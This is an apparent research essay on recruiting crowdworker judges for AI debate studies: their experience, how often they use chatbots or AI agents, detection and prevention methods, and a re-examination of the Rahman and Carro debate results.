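Experienced crowdworkers may well have been paid to rate chatbot answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 58 had used crowdsourcing to evaluate AI output. Prolific's *Take part in world-changing research studies* invites recruits to help train AIs, and Sacra describes the company as moving from academic research towards AI evaluation. About 63 per cent of the 2,500 Prolific participants surveyed in July 2026 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the AIMS survey had already found Prolific participants far more familiar with AI than its comparison sample.

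Experience rating AI text could affect a crowdworker's verdict in either direction. Someone who has spent months rewarding thorough, well-organised answers may favour the tidier debater, while someone used to catching invented sources may scrutinise a quotation from a trial report that most of the public would take on trust. Neither Velutharambath's team nor Sacra measured how rating AI text changes a person's later judgements, so researchers should treat the size and direction of the effect as unknown and collect data to test for it.

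Taking part in past persuasion studies could also affect how workers judge debates. Researchers often explain a study's purpose at the end, and Stewart and colleagues warn that workers may use these explanations to guess, rightly or wrongly, what the next researcher wants. A judge who has learned that the last study measured changes of mind may change their own mind to please the researcher, or resist changing it.

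The case for practised judges is that they follow instructions well. *Attentive Turkers* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2016) found that Mechanical Turk workers did better on attention checks than students did. The Japanese study also found that crowdworkers seemed to read instructions more carefully than students, and that having seen a check before made little difference to later performance, which suggests that their advantage is not just skill at spotting checks. *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels* adds that people who want to be paid may be willing to work for it. If that holds for a long debate, practised judges would be more likely to notice the correction about the 40 children.

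Practised judges may reach a different result from the public because they read better, even if both groups share the same values. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who notice the correction favour the hips, as do 40 per cent of people who miss it. If 80 per cent of practised judges notice it, 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent of them favour the hips. If half of the public would notice it, 50 per cent of the public would favour the hips. The practised judges read more competently, but their result is 6 points too high as an estimate of the region's verdict.

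### Caps, newcomer quotas and records

The most direct remedy is a cap on past studies. Since 2016, Prolific has let researchers filter participants by the number of studies they have completed, and Damer (2016), in *New prescreening filter*, gave fewer than ten as an example. Many researchers instead use such filters to require experience. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* admitted only people with at least 50 past studies, which excludes the participants whose inexperience most resembles the public's. A cap also has drawbacks. It misses experience on other platforms, as *Conducting Web-Based Experiments for Numerical Cognition Research* notes, and newcomers have little track record by which to judge their honesty. If the 2010 election survey is any guide, a cap could also raise the share of judges who took part because the topic interested them.

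Newcomer quotas are milder than a cap on past studies. The health authority could reserve 250 of its 500 places for people who have taken fewer than 100 studies. Choosing how many places to reserve is hard, because hardly anyone in the region has taken 100 studies, and a quota that matched the public would reserve nearly every place for newcomers, which amounts to a cap. Like most of the public, newcomers have little practice, but they have chosen to join a research platform and may differ from the public in other ways.

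Researchers can keep everyone in the sample, record each judge's experience and test whether verdicts vary with it. They should get the count of earlier studies from the platform, since *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016) quotes a warning from Chandler's team that self-reports miss some earlier participation. They have to ask the judges about any experience rating chatbots, preferably after the verdict so that the questions don't influence it. The test is statistically weak, because with 250 newcomers and 250 regulars, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 9 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many judges. If a gap does appear, the test won't show whether selection, conditioning or strategy caused it.

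For the hospital debate, the best choice is probably to record judges' survey experience and recruit equal numbers of newcomers and regulars, which guarantees enough newcomers to compare the two groups. The researcher should then publish both groups' shares. If newcomers give the hips 49 per cent and regulars 57, the combined figure of 53 depends on the arbitrary decision to recruit equal numbers.

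Only people who have already judged the same question are worth excluding outright. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, recommended tracking participants with the platform's own tools, though they also thought researchers exclude too many people. Each exclusion shrinks the pool for the next debate. Meyers, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the number of non-naïve participants in Mechanical Turk samples*, described the usual remedies as slow, costly and only sometimes effective.

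The number of places a researcher releases at once also affects how many regulars get in. Stewart and his co-authors found that small batches on Mechanical Turk drew on a pool of about 3,400 workers, and the largest on about 11,400. Higher pay did not widen the pool. They suspect that the most active workers took the places before anyone else saw them. Prolific's software spreads access more evenly, but a researcher who staggers a study across the week to reach shift workers should still make each batch large.

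## Keeping language models out of the judging

Even if a researcher recruits judges widely, balances them, tests their attention and records their experience, a verdict counted as a citizen's can still come from a chatbot. A judge could paste both sides of the hospital debate into a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and get a winner in seconds. That would spoil a response in any survey, but it also defeats the purpose of an AI debate, which is for people to supervise AI systems. If the judge uses the same model that is arguing for the drug, one of the debaters is helping to decide who won.

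### From tidying a sentence to handing over the study

Suppose the health authority asks each judge for a verdict and a few sentences of reasons. One judge writes "kids first, they got no other option" and has a chatbot correct the grammar. Another picks the hip operations and asks a chatbot to write the reasons. A third pastes the transcript into a chatbot and asks which side is right. A fourth lets an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, complete the whole study.

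Judges who use a language model only to polish their writing still supply both the verdict and the reasons. If the model writes the reasons, they mislead anyone who reads them to learn why people voted as they did, but the vote is still the judge's own. If a judge asks the model which side is right, or has it complete the whole study, the vote may be the model's.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) divides LLM pollution into three classes. In partial mediation, participants use a model for part of a task, and in full delegation they leave the whole study to one. In spillover, people behave differently because they expect AI or are used to it, even if nobody in the study uses any. Partial mediation covers everything from translating the instructions to asking what to answer. That is too broad for a debate,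 because it groups a judge who uses a model to correct her grammar with one who asks it for a verdict.

In *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, Zulkey (2024) interviews Janet Xu, who studies organisational behaviour at Stanford. Xu worries less about people who use a model to express an opinion they already hold than about people who rely on its account of what others think.

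A judge who asks a language model only for a second opinion may easily let it influence the verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them after seeing a model's suggested labels. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted enough of the suggestions to shift the overall mix of labels towards the model's. The researchers then used the labels to grade models. On some labels, a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, was as much as 0.56 higher than when it was graded against labels from unaided people. Debate could likewise look more successful than it was if the judges relied on a model similar to the debaters. However, the workers in this experiment received suggestions without asking, so it can't show how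 many judges would seek them.

Spillover can distort a debate even when every judge works unaided. Judges know that the debaters are AI systems, but they may also suspect that many of the other judges are, and take less care over a vote that seems to count for little. Some may start to see asking a chatbot as normal because everyone else seems to do it. Others may avoid polished phrasing for fear of sounding like a machine. Rilla and colleagues propose spillover as a hypothesis to test, and nobody has yet measured how much it changes judges' behaviour.

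There is also a case for tolerating some model use. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, discusses when researchers should accept it as part of how people ordinarily answer questions. If the authority wants to know how the region would vote after reading the debate at home, and a tenth of the region would ask a chatbot, then a sample where a tenth of the judges do so is arguably accurate. But crowdworkers probably consult chatbots more than the public does. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 per cent two years earlier, and that most of those who didn't were 50 or over. On Prolific, about 63 per cent of participants used ChatGPT every week. The argument also fails for a decision that needs public legitimacy,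 since the parents of the 40 children could hardly accept losing to a chatbot's preference.

### How many crowdworkers use a model

The earliest estimates of language model use by crowdworkers come from a summarising task. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked Prolific workers to condense a medical abstract of about 400 words into at least 100. They had trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before chatbots were common from summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two of the six researchers worked for Prolific. A few weeks earlier, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had run a similar study on Mechanical Turk.

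Later studies looked at AI use in surveys. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked roughly 800 Prolific participants whether they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, and promised that admitting it would not affect their access to future studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses the keystrokes of 928 people in three Prolific studies. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Zane Xu and Nathan Malkin logged what 250 people copied, pasted and typed during a survey about drones and privacy.

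Two 2026 preprints estimate how often AI agents complete entire surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* covers seven platforms.

| Data collected | Platform | Task | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early summer 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarise an abstract | Classifier and keystrokes | 33–46% | Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West |
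| 3 July 2023 | Prolific | Summarise an abstract | Classifier | 33–35% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| 23 July 2023 | Prolific | Summarise an abstract, no restrictions | Classifier | 27.6% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| 23 July 2023 | Prolific | The same | Self-report | 15.8% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| 23 July 2023 | Prolific | The same | Impossible speed or pasted traces of ChatGPT | 10.9% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
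| Published 2024 | Prolific | Any open-ended survey question so far | Self-report | About a third | Zulkey |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | Open-ended questions, with deterrents | Keystrokes and pasting | About 9% | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey | Pasting and self-report | 8% | *A Penny for Your Prompts* |
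| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey | Pasting and self-report | 83.7% | *A Penny for Your Prompts* |
| Published 2025 | Prolific | One open-ended question in a pilot | Any copying or pasting | 45% | Rilla and colleagues |
| Published 2026 | Mechanical Turk | Whole survey done by an agent | Automated check | 11–16% | *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* |
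| Published 2026 | Nine other platforms | Whole survey done by an agent | Automated check | 1% or less | *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* |
| Published 2026 | Seven platforms | Whole survey done by an agent | Several AI tests | 6–41% failed | *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* |

Few studies definitely include data collected in 2026. Sehgal and colleagues, whose records of Prolific submissions run to February 2026, describe AI-assisted submissions as rare and highly concentrated, even though everyone in their sample used ChatGPT weekly. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers from August 2025 to March 2026, and nine (5.8 per cent) admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Those nine were unpaid academics answering questions about this problem, so their rate is a poor guide to the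 rate among crowdworkers.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation in estimates of language model use comes from the choice of measure. Three estimates for one group of about 80 unrestricted Prolific workers on 23 July 2023 ranged from 10.9 to 27.6 per cent. The lowest counts only people who finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, so it misses anyone more careful. The highest depends on a classifier that can label fluent human writing as machine-written. The 45 per cent in the pilot by Rilla and colleagues is best read as an upper limit, because it includes people who copied a word to look it up.

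Whether people use a language model also depends on the task. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a model, whereas people answered an open question about drones in a median of 12 words. The survey of 800 people also asked whether they had ever used AI on such questions. Someone who had used it in one of 50 studies would count as a user in that survey, but the chance that they used it in any particular study would be only 2 per cent.

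Measured rates of language model use on Prolific fell from about 30 per cent in 2023 to 8 or 9 per cent in 2025, while chatbots became far more popular. The fall is weak evidence that crowdworkers changed their behaviour, because the 2025 studies used different tasks and measures, and the keystroke study used deterrents. Xu and Malkin also admitted only highly rated workers. Their 8 per cent is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent. The keystroke study's 9 per cent comes from a much larger sample and is the best single figure for written answers on Prolific, but it is now more than a year old.

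The two preprints on AI agents are harder to reconcile. Prolific funded the one that found hardly any agents outside Mechanical Turk and employs two of its researchers, including the lead author, Andrew Gordon, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The preprint used Prolific's own detection tool, which in a test flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that it was technically possible for AI agents to infiltrate surveys, objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool. The responses the tool flagged on Mechanical Turk were much worse than those of the chatbots the researchers tried, so they probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

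In the other preprint, 2.4 per cent of people tested in person failed the AI tests. If the tests caught every agent and 2.4 per cent of genuine online participants also failed, a 6 per cent failure rate would mean about 3.7 per cent were agents, and a 41 per cent rate about 40 per cent. People in a laboratory are probably more attentive than people taking surveys at home, and if careless participants fail more often, the true share of agents is lower than these estimates. AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, so a low count today is weak evidence that the count will be low next year.

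The Prolific-funded preprint also reports that differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effects of agents or of people using models. Platforms that recruit their own members, as Prolific does, did best. Prolific's funding is a reason for some caution about that ranking, though the independent comparison by Douglas and colleagues also ranked Prolific first.

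### The unmeasured verdict

Nearly all these estimates concern written answers, because writing leaves traces that researchers can find. Debate judges mainly choose between two options, and nobody has a good estimate of how often they ask a model to choose for them. The rate could be far higher or lower than the 8 or 9 per cent estimated for written answers.

Some evidence suggests that it is too high. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, only 67.4 per cent of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9 per cent of everyone else. All three current chatbots that the researchers tried answered it correctly, so the suspected users who failed were evidently not relying on a competent model for that question. The researchers suspect that some of them clicked at random. The people flagged in the keystroke study likewise gave less consistent answers to questionnaire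 items, although they outperformed others elsewhere by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Both findings are consistent with people using a model for written answers and clicking through other questions carelessly themselves. However, most of the suspected users in the drone survey came from Mechanical Turk and may behave differently from judges on Prolific.

A judge's incentive to use a model also depends on the study's design. A judge who wants to finish quickly can click "hips" in a second, which is less work than copying 1,500 words into a chatbot. If the judge also has to answer a recall question or write a paragraph of reasons, using a model becomes worthwhile, because it can do every task after one paste of the transcript. A conscientious judge may consult a model because the choice is hard and a second opinion seems responsible. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in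 Crowd Work*, the 2025 journal version of the summarising study, predicts that crowdworkers will soon use models for multiple-choice questions if they aren't already doing so.

In the drone survey, respondents suspected of using a language model answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from other people. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places and less keen on strict rules about data. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether these differences reflected a model's opinions or indiscriminate clicking. If they reflected a model's opinions, such errors would shift a verdict share in one direction instead of averaging out.

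A researcher could measure how often judges use language models by randomly assigning some to decide in a supervised video call and the rest to decide at home as usual. If both groups saw the same debates, a large gap between their verdicts would suggest outside help or greater carelessness at home. To distinguish between the two, the researcher would need to ask recall questions and record who copied the transcript.

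### Finding a model's hand in written reasons

Nobody knows for certain who used a model, so no detection method can be checked against the truth. Researchers can compare two methods, but agreement between them does not prove that either is right.

Paste records are the most useful evidence so far. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, as well as people who pasted text into every open-ended question. A single copy or paste is weak evidence, since 30.7 per cent of participants did one or the other. Someone who drafts answers in a word processor could be flagged wrongly, and someone who retypes a chatbot's answer would be missed. The pasting half of the test can't be used when judges give a verdict without written reasons, because a judge who copies the transcript into a chatbot has nothing to paste back.

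Keystroke records can catch some of those cases. The tool in the keystroke study flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether each person could have typed what they submitted. These checks show that the text came from outside the survey, but not that a language model wrote it. Flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so another person may have answered for some of them.

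Asking participants whether they used a language model is easy but unreliable. Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence that 31 people had used ChatGPT, but only 11 of them admitted it. Of the 689 people the researchers had not flagged, 31 also admitted it, so asking finds users that other methods miss. In the drone survey, none of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using a language model, although the paste records pointed to five. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8 per cent did, perhaps partly because people who click at random sometimes click "yes".

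Human raters are moderately good at spotting answers written by language models. Two researchers read the drone answers independently and mostly agreed about which looked artificial. Together they accepted as human-written the answers of 11 of the 46 participants whom the paste records and self-reports had flagged, and suspected six other participants. They tended to wrongly suspect people on Prolific and to miss model users on Mechanical Turk, probably because good human writing resembles a model's and edited model writing resembles a careless person's.

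Some open-ended questions draw different answers from models than from people. When Xu and Malkin asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. The others tended to choose a relative, a friend or a performer. Asked the shape of a red ball, 80.4 per cent of suspected users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6 per cent of the others said "round" or "circle". Such answers are grounds for suspicion but not proof, because plenty of people say "sphere". The questions also need to be tested on current models before reuse, since those models may answer differently.

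Completion time is a poor clue to whether someone used a language model. In the summarising study, people who admitted using one took 21.9 per cent less time than others. In the drone survey, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with about six for the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Many suspected users left the survey page often, but so did many other participants.

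When fewer judges use a language model, a larger share of the answers flagged by an automatic check will be genuine. Prolific reports from its own tests that its check is right 98.7 per cent of the time when it flags an answer as AI-generated, and that it wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of genuine answers. Both figures can be true only if nearly a third or more of the test answers came from a model. If only 2 per cent of 500 judges used one and the check caught nine of those ten people, it would also flag about three of the 490 honest judges, so only about 75 per cent of its flags would be correct. If 8 per cent used one, 93 per cent of its flags would be correct.

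Some estimates of AI use are untested. Mercer had GPT-4o sort more than 11,000 written answers into types, one of which was "probable AI". The model agreed with human coders 89 per cent of the time overall, but Pew added the AI category after the coders had finished, and they had filed such answers as relevant. The 89 per cent therefore does not measure how well GPT-4o recognises another model's writing.

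### Why model-written reasons sound alike

The reasons judges give matter to the health authority if it wants to know what residents found persuasive. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries that appeared machine-written were more similar to each other than human ones, scoring 45.6 per cent for similarity compared with 27.1 per cent. They were also better by one standard, keeping 40.1 per cent of the abstract's essential keywords compared with 31.2 per cent for human summaries. A researcher who rewards quality by that standard would therefore favour machine-written answers.

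The drone survey shows a similar pattern. Suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes each, compared with one for human answers, but they resembled each other more closely. Human respondents wanted their data deleted nearly three times as often as suspected AI users did. A model asked about the £10 million would probably mention the children's short lives, the older people's pain, the cost and the quality of the trial. An official who read 50 such answers could conclude that residents had carefully weighed all of these, when most might have cared about only one.

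Models also soften what people say. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared model-written answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. Zulkey reports that people used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. If a model turns a judge's contempt for "old people who had their turn" into a remark about competing priorities, the authority misses something it might need to know.

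Removing suspected AI users can unbalance the sample. In the survey of 800 people, those who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI. Reserving places for newcomers to avoid professional survey takers may therefore bring in more AI users.

### Detecting copied verdicts without any text

Writing style and keystrokes do little to reveal language model use when a judge only clicks an answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for multiple-choice answers that needs no answer key. The test is based on peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's.

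Simply rewarding agreement would backfire, because people who copy the same chatbot agree with each other more than honest people do. The researcher therefore first collects a model's own verdict on every debate and groups the debates by that verdict. Within each group, a judge gains when their verdict matches a peer's on the same debate, and loses when it matches the peer's verdict on a different one:

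score = rate of matching on the same debate − rate of matching on different debates with the same model verdict

Suppose the model favours the first debater in a group of debates. Two honest judges both choose the first debater in 50 per cent of them, both choose the second in 30 per cent, and disagree in the other 20 per cent, with each judge choosing the first debater in half of the disagreements. Their choices on the same debate therefore match 80 per cent of the time. Each judge chooses the first debater 60 per cent of the time, so one judge's choice in one debate matches the other's choice in a different debate in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases. Their score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28, because both noticed things about particular debates that could not be inferred from the model's verdict.

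Two other judges might both copy a chatbot that picks the first debater in 95 per cent of this group, with the exceptions falling at random each time they ask. They would match in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of cases, well above the rate for the honest pair. But their verdicts on different debates would match just as often, so their score would be zero.

With more than two possible answers, the method has to learn which pairs of answers count as a match. For answers a and b, and model verdict k, it calculates

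Δ(a, b | k) = P(a, b | k) − P(a | k) × P(b | k)

where P(a, b | k) is how often one judge answers a and the other b on the same question. A pair counts as a match if Δ is above zero. For two honest judges who both choose the first debater, Δ is 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14. Adding up the sizes of all the Δs, and averaging over the model's verdicts, gives I, a measure of how much two people's answers have in common beyond what the model's answer already explains. In the example I is 0.56, and the expected score is half of it.

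The method's guarantees depend on assumptions about three kinds of answer: X, which a person gives honestly; C, which a person copies from a chatbot; and Z, which the researcher gets from a model. The strongest guarantee, that no form of cheating beats honesty by more than a small margin, needs two conditions:

- Once Z is known, C gives almost no further information about the true answer.
- Once Z and the true answer are known, two people's copied answers are almost unrelated.

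Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers rated for offensiveness and similar traits, and on 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers that Prolific participants compared. Neither condition generally held. Separate answers from the same model stayed related even after the researchers controlled for another answer from that model.

A weaker condition did hold when the researcher and the cheats used the same model:

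I(X₁; X₂ | Z) > the larger of I(C₁; C₂ | Z) and I(C₁; X₂ | Z)

Two honest people must have more in common, beyond the model's answer, than two copiers do or than a copier and an honest person do. This protects only against simple cheating, in which someone answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It offers no guarantee against a judge who forms a view, asks a chatbot, and sometimes defers to it, as a conscientious person looking for a second opinion might.

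To test the method, the researchers replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the comparisons of chatbot answers, the closest of these tasks to judging a debate, the method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheat 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the best alternative and 50 per cent for chance. On the comment-rating tasks, the method's figure ranged from 85 to 94 per cent. These results may not carry over to current models, since all five that the researchers tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

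The method needs many answers from each person. Workers answered about 73 questions each in one dataset and 180 in the other, while a judge of the hospital debate gives one verdict. Only a programme where the same people judge dozens of debates could use the method, and those people would no longer be new to the task. A more serious problem is that when values are contested, a judge with rare priorities will seldom match a peer and may score as badly as a copier. Discarding the lowest scorers could then remove honest judges with minority views from a sample meant to represent them.

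### What prevention has achieved

In the second part of the summarising study, the largest experiment on prevention, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups of about 80. Some groups received a request, and some faced a hurdle that made copying harder. The classifier's estimates of model use were as follows.

| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
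|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Explicitly asking workers not to use a language model, combined with either hurdle, cut the classifier's estimate of the share using one by more than 40 per cent, to about one in six. Asking workers to use their own words had little effect. Without a hurdle, the explicit request lowered the estimate only from 27.6 to 24.0 per cent, while the share who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8 to 3.0 per cent. The groups were small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a ban may reduce admissions of use more than use itself.

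In the journal version, the explicit request also reduced the share of essential keywords in the summaries by 5.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that it made honest workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. A debate judge given the same instruction might avoid quoting the trial report when explaining a verdict.

Xu and Malkin told 50 Prolific participants that the survey needed the real opinions of real people, and asked them to agree to complete it without AI. The paste records flagged none of them, but flagged four of the 50 participants who received no such request. The difference could easily be due to chance, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. Xu and Malkin still recommend the request because it takes only one page and may remind honest people of what the study needs.

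Blocking paste worked poorly on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of the 51 workers who could not copy or paste used a model, compared with 83.7 per cent of those who could. Some model use may have gone undetected, since blocking paste also removed the main evidence of it. Among the blocked workers, 29.4 per cent of answers were junk, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Many of these workers apparently had no intention of answering properly, with or without a chatbot. The block might work better on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin did not test it, but they advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it.

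Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting on Prolific after a pilot in which 45 per cent of participants had copied or pasted something. In the main study, which also had checks for automated programs, 4.7 per cent tried to copy or paste. Several participants still passed every check and submitted identical nonsense. The researchers did not randomly assign the measures, so it is unclear which of them worked.

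Supervised sessions are the most promising remedy, but they have the least evidence behind them. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video calls in which people answer aloud, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places supervised settings in its lower-risk group. Neither tested how much supervision reduces model use. Supervision also changes who takes part, because someone willing to judge a debate alone at home may not want a stranger watching. Those who do take part may be shyer about saying aloud that older patients should wait. A citizens' assembly is already supervised, although members can still ask a chatbot about the £10 million after they leave.

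Clearer writing may prevent some AI use without burdening anyone. Among the 800 Prolific participants, many of those who used AI said they turned to it when the instructions were unclear, and the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Shortening a survey seems to matter less. Xu and Malkin suspected 2 per cent of participants of using AI in a ten-minute version and 8 per cent in a five-minute one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but neither version involved anything as long as a debate transcript.

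### What researchers do now

Of the 100 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The figure was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed it. The 44 relied mainly on two signs, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, and 63.6 per cent of them mentioned each. Both signs are weak evidence, as the human raters' mistakes and the slow times in the drone survey show.

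Nearly all of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions. Of those who took precautions, 67.7 per cent used warnings, 61.3 per cent used attention checks, and about a third disabled pasting. Half of the ten who did nothing said they were unsure what to do. When the 44 found suspect answers, 56.8 per cent excluded them, 27.3 per cent kept them with a label, and 13.6 per cent kept them as normal. Some used more than one approach. Nearly 39 per cent rejected the workers' submissions, which is harsh because the evidence against workers is often wrong.

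For the hospital debate, a simple safeguard is to collect the judges' verdicts before telling them that they must explain their choice, so that wanting help with the writing doesn't lead them to use a chatbot before they vote. The researcher can then ask for one short reason and record any copying from the transcript and pasting into the answer. Finally, the researcher can ask whether the judge used AI, and for which part, and promise that the answer won't affect payment. If a judge used AI only for the reason, the researcher can count the vote and set the reason aside.

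## Checking a debate result that rests on crowd judges

A published debate result is often just two percentages, the judges' accuracy before and after the debate. How far readers can trust those figures depends on who the judges were, which ones the researchers excluded, and how many different people gave the verdicts. Two experiments with Prolific judges, one by Rahman and colleagues and one by Carro and colleagues, report enough detail for readers to assess this.

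| Experiment | Judges | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 51 | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 68 | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Earlier experiments with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text, according to Carro and colleagues. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a story that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate such questions, and their non-expert human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues.

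### From 39,736 eligible people to 51 judges

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with firm beliefs about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. They defined sceptics as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Finding such people took several rounds of selection.

| Stage | People | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible on Prolific | 39,736 | Lived in the United States, spoke English, had declared themselves for or against the vaccines |
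| Screening survey | 650 | Took a place and gave valid answers |
| Shortlist | 158 | Clear and consistent answers, demographic balance |
| Consultancy | 68 | Thorough answers, adequate time spent |
| Debate | 51 | Thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning during consultancy |

About one in 780 eligible people judged debates. In each session, the judge read a claim, such as "homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones", and marked it true or false. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing from a pool of reliable and misleading sources that the judge couldn't open. The judge could question the debaters between rounds. At the end, the judge voted again and explained the decision in writing. A session took about 11 minutes.

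The last cut, from 68 judges to 51, complicates the comparison between debate and consultancy. The researchers ran the consultancy sessions first and kept only the judges who did well for the debates. The debate judges were therefore better than the average consultancy judge, and they had already practised on an average of 6.6 sessions. Some of debate's 10-point advantage may come from this selection and practice.

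A rough calculation shows how much selection could matter. Suppose the 17 people who left had scored 50 per cent after consultancy, the same as guessing, and that everyone had judged equally many claims. For the whole group to average 60 per cent, the other 51 must have scored about 63.3 per cent. Debate's advantage among those 51 people would then be 6.8 points instead of 10.1. The size of this effect is a guess. Before reading any arguments, the debate judges were only 1.8 points more accurate than the consultancy judges, so the selection did not favour people who already knew much more. But the researchers selected for skill at weighing arguments, which is different from knowing the answer beforehand. They have released their data, so a better test is to compare the 51 judges' accuracy in debates with their own accuracy in consultancies.

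The gain from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent within debate doesn't depend on the consultancy group, and it is fairly good evidence that debate helped these particular judges. In the published version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported an advantage for debate over consultancy of between 4 and 10 per cent across the two topics.

### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues avoided repeated judging by giving each person a single session. Their questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or had only funded research into them. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate was at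 most 600 words long.

Head counts make the percentages easier to assess. Of the 92 debate judges, 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards, because 19 corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer. In consultancy, 16 of the 80 judges corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a right answer. The consultancy judges' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the debate judges' rose from 58 to 68.

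The starting figure of 41.3 per cent is suspiciously low, because random guessing would score about 50. If the group started low by chance, part of the 16-point rise may just be a return towards 50. Two other groups in the study provide a check, since they also read a debate and voted again before discussing it. One group of 127 judges rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, and another of 105 rose from 50.5 to 54.3. Together, the three groups gave 157 right answers out of 324 before the debate and 190 afterwards, or 48.5 and 58.6 per cent. This gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than the 16-point rise because it is based on more than three times as many people.

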